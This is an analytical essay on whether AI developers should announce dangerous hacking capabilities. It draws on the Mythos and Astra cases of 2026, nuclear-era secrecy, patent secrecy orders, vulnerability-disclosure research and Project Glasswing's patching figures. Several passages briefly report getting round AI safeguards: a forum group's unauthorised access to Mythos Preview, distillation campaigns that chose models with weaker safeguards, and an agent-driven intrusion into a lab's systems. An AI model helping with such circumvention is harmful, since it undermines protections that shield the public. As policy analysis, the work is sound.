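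However, OpenAI still had resources it could shift to its best model. In March it decided to shut down its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for Spud. Competition can persuade a company in this position to put more into its best model. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in September, during the Navier–Stokes episode, when a rumour led OpenAI to redirect computing power within a day. Companies may well be racing as hard as they can, in that everyone works long hours and nobody wants to come second, but they can still choose what to race towards.

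So an announcement could have accelerated OpenAI in April 2026. The timing of GPT-5.5 suggests that the Mythos Preview announcement didn't noticeably do so in the first few weeks, but the specialised models of June and August leave open the possibility that it did later.

### Records that could settle it

An investigator would need the plans that OpenAI, Google and other developers had made before they knew about Mythos. Because of the leak, those plans would have to date from before late March, not just before 7 April. The most useful details would be the planned start of each training run, the chips and staff assigned to it, and the intended release date. If a run started on its planned date, the announcement didn't bring it forward. If managers moved it up by a month during the second week of April, and their messages mention Mythos, that would be strong evidence of pursuit.

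Comparing projects within a company would help separate the announcement's effects from those of ordinary competition. News about hacking gives a developer a reason to hurry its work on coding and security, but not its work on image generation. If all its projects sped up together, the cause was probably something broader, such as new chips, new investment or pressure from customers. Comparing the number of days a company planned for safety testing with the number it used would also be useful.

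GPT-5.5 is a poor subject for this exercise because so much of the work on it was complete by the time of the announcement. Astra, which was in internal testing by early August, four months after the announcement, is a better one because OpenAI could have set or changed part of its schedule in response. For China, the equivalent records would be procurement contracts, state research budgets and the leading laboratories' computing plans.

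### The "Critical" rating

On 7 August OpenAI said it could no longer rule out a "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra. Three days later it still rated GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber "High", one level lower. In December 2026 both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra were rated "Critical". In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, AISI reported that both models took over its most difficult simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, but AISI says the result supports the "Critical" rating.

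After the rating, rivals' visible actions resembled OpenAI's in April. On 6 October, five weeks after OpenAI confirmed the rating, Anthropic expanded its own programme for verified security professionals. The programme now offers three levels of access to the company's most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocked requests. OpenAI had introduced a similar scheme with two levels in August. Anthropic's expansion widens access for defenders, and the company could have planned it without any prompting from OpenAI. Chen's article appeared twelve days after OpenAI confirmed the rating, but the OpenAI model he named was the older GPT-5.5-Cyber.

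Linking a faster training run to the rating would be even harder than linking one to the Mythos announcement. Anthropic's rivals knew about Mythos Preview for two months before they could buy a comparable model. OpenAI's rivals had 27 days between the first warning about Astra and its release, after which they could respond to the product itself.

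## Whether announcing invites theft, and whether silence prevents it

A competitor that can't quickly build a new capability can try to steal it. An announcement identifies a company worth stealing from, and it may persuade a thief to spend more on the attempt. Silence avoids this only until people find out another way, as they did with the atomic bomb.

### What a thief learns

Suppose one of ten companies has a model that can break into well-defended networks, and a small criminal group doesn't know which. The group has time to attack one company, with a 5% chance of getting in. If it picks at random, its chance of reaching the model is 0.5%. An announcement that names the company raises this to 5%.

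An intelligence service with enough staff to attack all ten has a 5% chance without any announcement. The news improves its odds only if it then moves its best people to target that company, and a service with informants in the leading laboratories would probably have done so already. Kokotajlo expects China to find out anyway. He adds in a footnote to his AI Futures Project essay that a company's published safety arguments wouldn't help China race faster, and that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate this harm from openness. Outsiders can do little to check his forecast about Chinese intelligence.

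### Unauthorised users of Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and used it regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They got in through an Anthropic vendor's computer systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic and that the group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group apparently used the model without taking its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access once it found out, which it couldn't have done if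 they had stolen the weights.

Although the date suggests that the announcement attracted the group, its members were probably looking for something like Mythos Preview before 7 April. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* describes them as focused on gathering information about unreleased models, and Fortune had revealed the model's existence in March. They may have learned from the announcement that the model was now in use outside Anthropic, and so when to try. But the weakness in the vendor's systems would have existed even if Anthropic had given the same people access without announcing it.

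The number of people with access explains more. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". (He also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease with which a forum group had done so.)

Some arithmetic supports his point about numbers. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, puts the spies at less than 0.1% of the project's employees. If each person with access to a secret independently had a 0.1% chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one would do so would be 5% for 50 people, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. A developer that gave its model to thousands of defenders without announcing it would therefore run much the same risk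 as Anthropic did. Confidential reports are safer if they contain only a warning, because a leaked warning doesn't let anyone use the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Competitors can also copy a model by distillation, without breaking in anywhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for five of them:

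| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Anthropic made the counts and attributions itself, and it has an interest in the result because it campaigns for limits on chip exports and argues that distillation undermines them. The counts don't measure how much ability the copiers gained.

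The details suggest that copiers target the models they can access. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, one of the laboratories accused in February, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Yet Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, its most publicised models, which the general public couldn't use. Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, which was publicly available. After Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, Zhipu turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

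Publicity could still have influenced what Zhipu was looking for. Zhipu targeted hacking skills in the months after the Mythos announcement, while preparing its own GLM 5.3 model, but Anthropic does not say why.

Keeping quiet about a model's dangerous abilities does little to stop others from copying them once the model is on sale. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. A developer that sold a dangerous model without mentioning the danger could therefore pass those abilities on to a copier who wasn't looking for them.

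### Security inside a laboratory

In October 2026, researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. It also said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

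This is one incident at one company, and the researchers reported what they found. But they could read messages and meeting notes, where employees discuss capability findings, so a company can guard its weights well and still fail to keep a dangerous finding secret. An intruder who reads that a model has crossed a capability threshold learns everything a bare announcement would have revealed, and the company may never find out.

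### The physicists who stopped publishing

Physicists faced the same choice between publishing and silence in 1939. Weart reconstructs it from their letters and telegrams in *Scientists with a secret*. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had suspected since 1933 that a chain reaction might release the energy in atomic nuclei. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

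In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms could split. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" By mid-March their group had detected the neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had just published the same discovery but had not reported how many neutrons each split released, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Szilard's allies cabled Paris, asking the team not to publish further results.

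The French refused because they believed in open science, doubted that everyone would honour a pact, and needed to be first with discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. They also expected papers circulating privately in four countries to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. They thought the secret was already out because an American press release had wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington.

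On 22 April 1939 *Nature* printed an estimate that each split uranium nucleus releases three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, which began to support research, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. The paper is a well-documented case of a publication setting off rival state programmes, but it gave other physicists a measurement they could use, which a bare announcement would not.

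A second attempt at secrecy succeeded in 1940, after war had broken out in Europe. That spring, Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to keep secret his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down in a reactor. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, of which they never had enough. Publishing Fermi's value could have corrected their mistake, and Weart thinks it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

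Journals were still publishing other sensitive papers. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium, because its authors had not seen the connection with bombs. That month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee released harmless papers and showed the others only to selected researchers. Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit for being first. Within a few weeks, the physicists were censoring all American fission research without any help from the government.

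### How the Soviet Union found out

Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron, searched foreign journals for work on fission. He found that British, American and German physicists had published nothing on it for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. According to the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books, *The Advisors*, a book by the physicist Herbert York, quotes a Soviet colleague's recollection that the lack of any American response to Flerov's own discovery was among the things that convinced the Soviets.

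Flerov could draw this conclusion because physicists had published freely on fission and then stopped. An AI developer that has published hacking scores for every model would give rivals a similar clue if it omitted the scores for a new one, while a developer that had never published them would reveal nothing by staying silent.

Spies continued to supply nuclear research after the journals stopped publishing it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that they passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. Two of them separately delivered the design of the plutonium bomb, which helped reassure the Soviets that the design was not American disinformation. Another spy at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times (2019).

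The stolen design also helped the Soviet Union get around a shortage of high-quality uranium ore, most of which the United States and its allies had bought up. The poorer Soviet ore made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to produce, but it was good enough to make plutonium. Limits on chip exports have a similar weakness if a rival with fewer chips can copy the results of someone else's training.

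The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes the historian David Holloway's judgement that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spying, so espionage saved two or three years. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them much uncertainty. Holloway's estimate seems more plausible, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, though it is still a judgement about what would have happened without spying.

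### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

Stalin knew about the American project during the war, but this did not lead him to make an all-out effort of his own. Holloway thinks espionage would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to it at the time. Stalin's priorities changed after the United States destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later he put the Soviet programme under a special committee led by Lavrenty Beria, his security chief, and gave it first call on the country's resources.

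People who oppose announcements can cite this sequence, because the public demonstration came before the all-out Soviet effort. But Stalin can't have learned much from Hiroshima about whether a bomb was possible, since his spies had been reporting on one for years. He did learn what the bomb could do and how much power it gave the United States. That mainly gave a rival more reason to want a bomb, not more reason to expect to succeed in building one. An AI company's announcement is also a much weaker demonstration than the destruction of a city. A closer parallel would be a devastating AI attack on real infrastructure, which would alarm other governments whether or not the developer had published its test results.

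Days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, officials thought citizens of a democracy should know about such weapons and that the Soviets could easily get most of the information anyway. They also hoped an approved account would stop uncontrolled disclosures by journalists and former employees. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought only the most advanced technical secrets needed protection. His critics feared that even a general outline would save a rival time.

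Gordin thinks the critics of the Smyth Report were mostly right. Soviet managers used it as a guide to methods of separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. Its omissions also suggested which methods probably didn't work, and spies filled some of the gaps. The report was much more detailed than a statement that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's April account of how it tested Mythos Preview falls in between, because it described a working set-up but withheld the training methods.

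### Eleven thousand secret patents

Secrecy worked better for many less famous wartime inventions. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, and violators eventually faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 such orders, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all of those still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this mass cancellation to study the effects of secrecy.

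To find out whether the secrecy had worked, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent application filed during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret applications. He tracked how often the words appeared in the text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret applications were no more common than other new words. That year their use jumped, and it stayed higher for at least a decade. In the books, words from applications that officials had reviewed but not made secret showed no such jump, which suggests that the orders had kept the ideas out of print.

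The orders also held back later inventions. Applications from early in the war stayed secret for years, while those from 1945 stayed secret for only months. Among companies without government research contracts, the secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for the difference between ordinary patents from the same years. The gap came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original and then faded, so secrecy delayed follow-on work but didn't permanently prevent it. But companies that had received many orders, especially small ones without government contracts, were less likely to patent in the affected fields even as late as 1960.

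Secrecy seems to have reduced product sales too. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

This is good evidence that secrecy can keep an invention from people who rely on published sources. It is little help in judging whether secrecy stops spies, because their copies don't show up in books or patents, and Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents because they were unusually secret and stayed so after 1945. These orders were also backed by the threat of prison, whereas an AI company that keeps quiet may do so voluntarily, and many of its competitors are working on nearly the same thing.

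### What gives an AI project away

Leaks revealed both Mythos and OpenAI's Spud before their developers announced them. Big training runs also require chips, buildings and electricity, so suppliers and utilities can estimate a project's size, though not what the model can do.

Employees who change jobs bring their new employer knowledge that would be hard to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste (a feel for which problems are worth pursuing), which people learn mostly by working with experienced colleagues.

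Sometimes a competitor makes the same discovery without anyone revealing it. OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos, so it would probably have found GPT-5.5's hacking skill in its own tests even if Anthropic had said nothing.

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months between a capability's first existence and its announcement may already be out of date. He published it in 2025, in an essay he said had been in his drafts for a year. Recent gaps look shorter, at about four weeks from pretraining to release for GPT-5.5 and a day from conclusion to warning for Astra. But in both cases the company chose to publish. Capabilities that laboratories are still hiding can't be counted, so the known cases make the typical gap look shorter than it is.

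Kokotajlo expects the gap to grow. He predicts that laboratories will improve their security and divide their staff into closed groups, and that AI systems will do more of the research, so fewer people will need to know about it. He also thinks leaders will want to hide the most powerful systems for longer, because they fear public backlash, government intervention and rivals who would race harder. If only 50 people knew a secret, the earlier arithmetic would give a 5% chance of a leak from inside, not counting theft by hackers.

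### How much time silence buys

Hiding that a capability exists probably does little to delay a state with good spies. Keeping the methods secret could delay it longer. The Soviet Union got its bomb four years after the United States, and Holloway estimates that it would have needed six or seven without espionage. Those extra years might have mattered. In 1948 Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that his new bomb would deter the United States from intervening.

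In AI, the delay would probably be much shorter, because rivals start closer together and can reach the same abilities through their own research. It would also depend on what the secret was. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that stolen ideas help most when progress comes from a few abstract insights, and less when it comes from building larger models, because a thief would still need the chips.

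Silence keeps a finding from a commercial competitor without spies until a leak, a release or the competitor's own discovery. By Kokotajlo's estimate that could be three to nine months, but with Astra it would have been 27 days at most. Hearing that much later delays the competitor's own model by the same amount only if it would have started work as soon as it heard.

Small groups of criminals mostly can't build a frontier model, even if they read about one. They have to wait until a company sells access with weak safeguards, someone steals the weights, or an open-weight model catches up. AISI estimated in 2025 that catching up took six to ten months. A developer can delay such groups by restricting who uses its model and guarding the weights, and it can do both after a public announcement. Staying silent as well would mainly protect the developer from groups that had not yet thought of looking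 for such a model.

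## Whether silence costs defenders time

A developer that stays silent about a dangerous capability keeps the news from defenders, who then lose part of their head start, the time between a warning and the day attackers have the same capability. An announcement can also shorten the head start by helping attackers get the capability sooner, so the choice depends on whether silence or an announcement would shorten it more.

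### Counting the months

Suppose attackers will have a new hacking capability in six months if nobody announces it, or in five months if the developer announces it today. Defenders need five months to prepare, and without an announcement they would take four months to learn of the capability in some other way. If the developer announces it, defenders finish preparing just as attackers get the capability. If the developer stays silent, defenders finish in month nine, three months after attackers get it.

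Announcing therefore helps defenders whenever it speeds attackers up by less than the delay it avoids. Here it gains defenders four months minus one, or three months. The six months and the five months do not change this result, but they affect how much it matters. If attackers were 20 months away, for example, defenders would be ready in time either way. Announcing would only bring attacks forward by a month if no defence existed.

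Publicizing a dangerous capability probably gives little speed-up to criminals who can't build a frontier model. How long silence delays defenders depends on how else they would learn of the capability. Silence until a public release would have delayed them by at most 27 days with Astra and about nine weeks with Anthropic's Mythos-class models. The delay is longest when a developer never releases the model and defenders first learn of the capability from an attack.

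This calculation assumes that defenders start work when they hear a warning, and that attackers gain little from it. Researchers have tested both assumptions on a smaller kind of warning, the publication of a single software flaw.

### What happens when someone publishes a flaw

A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it at once, which is called full disclosure, or tell the maker first and the public later. Supporters of full disclosure say publicity forces makers to release a patch. Opponents say it leaves users defenceless until the patch arrives.

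The main evidence on vendors' behaviour is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which found that disclosure raised the chance that a vendor would release a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, replotted the paper's 2001 to 2003 data and argued that the raw curves contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. But raw curves can mislead if finders keep the worst flaws private, because vendors will fix those quickly due to their severity, making private reports look more effective than they are.

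Attackers also react to disclosures and patches. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots to count attempts to exploit 328 flaws during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so traffic that matches a known method of attack is almost certainly an attack. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks spiked, probably because the patch showed attackers where the fault was and many users had not installed it, and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

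The result for secret flaws is encouraging for openness, but it rests on few cases, with 38 secret flaws in the sample at the start and only five by the end. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, as the researchers acknowledged, and a spy would save a secret flaw for that kind of attack.

A later study, Mitra and Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), had far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. The attacks also ended sooner, and their total number was about the same. In an article for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra wrote that attackers give up on a flaw when attacks stop working, so the earlier end suggests that defenders deployed countermeasures faster.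 They did not conclude that either policy was better.

Publishing a working attack is harder to justify than publishing news of a flaw. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's analysis of 473 exploited flaws. When someone published attack code before a patch existed, criminals gained a critical head start and companies did not hurry to fix the flaw. Ready-made attack code seems to help mostly attackers, whereas news of a flaw seems to help both sides about equally.

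An AI company that announces a capability threshold discloses less than any of these researchers did. A criminal who read in April that Mythos Preview could find flaws in every major operating system still had none to use, but defenders had nothing specific to patch either. They could search their own code with weaker models, install updates sooner and hire people, but these measures are slower and less specific than applying a known fix.

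Attackers may also react faster now than they did when the old measurements were taken. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. He argues that withholding details until a patch is ready therefore protects users less than it used to. If he is right, the spike after a patch comes sooner than it did in 2003, and users have less time to install the patch.

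### Why software is easier to defend than biology

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. They considered whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether attackers could use it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. A detailed paper brings less capable groups into that zone, and working code extends it further.

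A warning also doesn't help defenders who already know about the danger, as when a technology has only one obvious misuse and everyone has seen it. If the danger is new to them, the value of the warning depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard that solution is to spread. Publication can lead more people to work on the problem, but this won't produce a solution if none is possible.

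Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Fixing a website protects all its visitors at once. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the lock system, building by building. Some viruses, such as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of HIV, are even harder to defend against because nobody knows how to make a vaccine for them.

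The head-start calculation can mislead when a countermeasure takes a long time to develop. If a countermeasure to an engineered virus took 24 months instead of five, and the other numbers stayed the same, an announcement would leave the public exposed for 19 months, from month five to month 24. Silence would leave it exposed for 22 months, from month six to month 28. The announcement appears to gain three months, but a single release of the virus in either period could do most of the damage before the countermeasure arrived. The number of people who attempt a release matters more, and an announcement could increase it. Defenders can take some quicker steps, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but a confidential report to the companies that sell it could achieve much of that without an announcement.

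Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers had borrowed their arguments for openness too readily from computer security. Much AI misuse exploits social habits, which are hard to change. They described criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone, an attack that works because people reasonably rely on voices to recognise each other. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases.

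That conclusion is a weaker objection to announcements about hacking, because hacking models attack the systems that Shevlane and Dafoe considered easiest to repair. They were also writing about research that others could use to build something. But they rejected the common excuse for publishing that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and said researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. One company's warning may hardly speed up its rivals, but the combined effect could be large if every developer used that reasoning to publish detailed elicitation methods.

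### What defenders did with the Mythos warning

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with defenders, is the largest test so far of what defenders can do with a head start. Anthropic reported that by 22 May 2026 its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic systems, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

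Mozilla's fixes show the scheme working as intended, because the organisation that found the flaws also controlled the code. Open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, went more slowly. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for open-source findings of all severities by 2 November:

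| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only about 12% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Many reports were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, so the share should rise. But finding flaws is no longer the slow part, and Anthropic names human review as the bottleneck. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside firm checking them first, some at the maintainers' request.

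Critics read these figures more harshly. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries in June but complained that maintainers had patched almost none of them and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explained that this is the number of findings with the status "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger. The figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, so it is the better measure of protection. Cornelißen also pointed out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders can't count what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products.

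VulnCheck's other figures are harder to interpret than its headline implies. It linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have fixed them in time. VulnCheck also criticised Anthropic for the 1,654 findings marked as duplicates. Yet if several people find a flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model could find it too. An old objection, which Arora, Nandkumar and Telang attribute to Rescorla (2004), is that hunting for flaws barely improves the software. But the duplicates suggest that findable flaws are few enough for defenders and attackers to sometimes find the same ones.

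Governments and banks also used the model. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing with Mythos had exposed flaws in classified American systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists eleven launch partners, of which JPMorganChase was the only bank. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account.

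Most of these results required access to the model, which Anthropic could have arranged without telling the public. Only what organisations outside the scheme did can be credited to publicity. Anthropic says the project spurred many of them to search their own code with models already on sale. Customers of its Claude Security tool used one such model, Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Anthropic profits from the tool, and some customers would have bought it without hearing of Mythos. Even so, businesses seem to have patched their own code faster than volunteers acting on reports from strangers.

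### The cost of hurrying

Every report, even a false one, takes someone's time. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. A patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average. Maintainers of the data transfer software curl had published 34 newer reports from Anthropic by November. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

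Exaggerated severity ratings waste more effort, because maintainers deal with the most alarming reports first. In figures Cornelißen relays, Claude rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Overload can also defeat confidentiality. Curl's maintainers couldn't keep up with private reports from all sources, so since 26 October they have accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, where attackers can read them too.

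Hurried patches can break the systems they protect. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that officials and companies had no evidence of a link between them or of a cyberattack, but the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That explanation covers only one outage, and nobody has compared the damage from such failures with the damage from the attacks the patches prevented. In the head-start calculation, an organisation that skips testing might be ready in four months instead of five, but it runs a greater risk of breaking its own systems.

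### Telling some people first

Coordinated disclosure is the security industry's compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and hiding it. The finder tells the software maker privately and holds back the details until users have time to protect themselves. By convention, the finder publishes 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline gives the maker a reason to act. Ransbotham and Mitra warn that private reports without public pressure can hide how urgent a problem is.

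Anthropic's ledger reveals each flaw in stages. Before Anthropic contacts the maintainers, the public sees only a date and a hash. After the report goes out, the ledger shows the report's status and severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear when the disclosure period ends, so attackers learn little before then.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposed a similar system for AI capabilities that people could use for harm. Developers and others who found evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator, either voluntarily or because the law required it. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to government agencies and companies that could analyse the danger and respond to it. The system was meant to give these defenders as much time as possible before the capability spread.

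Disclosing a dangerous capability is harder to coordinate than disclosing a software flaw. Someone who finds a flaw in Firefox can report it to Mozilla, which can fix it for everyone. Nobody can patch the fact that a model is good at hacking, and the defenders include everyone who runs a computer. A coordinator would have to choose whom to warn and when to make the warning public. Publication of a flaw can wait for the patch, but there may be no equivalent event for a capability, so a confidential report could stay secret indefinitely unless someone set a deadline.

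Anthropic's April announcement was coordinated disclosure in most respects, because the company publicized the capability, withheld the details of unpatched flaws, and gave selected defenders the model first. Unlike in O'Brien and colleagues' proposal, the company chose the defenders itself. It also gave up the advantage that a confidential channel has in Ding's model.

### Defenders who hear late

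Suppose a confidential report reaches the defenders of 60% of vulnerable computers and doesn't speed up attackers. In the earlier example, these defenders are ready in month five, a month before the attackers. The other 40% of computers have no protection until month nine, so they are exposed for three months, an average of 1.2 months across all computers. If a public announcement gets all defenders ready in month five but speeds up attackers by one month, no computers are exposed. If it speeds up attackers by three months, all computers are exposed for two months, and the confidential report is better. Average exposure is the same under both options if the announcement speeds up attackers by 2.2 months.

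Some defenders are more exposed than others, which an average doesn't show. Anthropic's launch partners were mostly large American technology companies that already had some of the best security teams. Choosing them was reasonable, because a fix by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many people who have never heard of Mythos. It did less for a hospital that relies on old equipment or a town whose water company has written its own control software. Such organisations need to know early that they will soon have to install patches much faster, and they won't learn this from a confidential report to software makers. Ransbotham and Mitra similarly argued that disclosure in general may do the most harm to weaker, poorer and less sophisticated groups.

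Other countries may also have to wait for test results. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, recommended that the British and American AI safety institutes share testing standards and software freely with their counterparts abroad, but withhold the results of tests on unreleased models from the wider network of institutes until release, with possible exceptions for trusted allies. Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak, and leaked results could point competitors to research they had not thought promising. Under this policy, a country with no leading AI developer might not learn of a dangerous capability until the model was released.

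Anthropic has gradually widened access to Mythos. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project. On 21 August, the company added Mythos 5 to Claude Security and set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot question the model directly, which Anthropic considers much less risky than open access (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*). In October, Anthropic launched a free scanner that sends open-source maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*).

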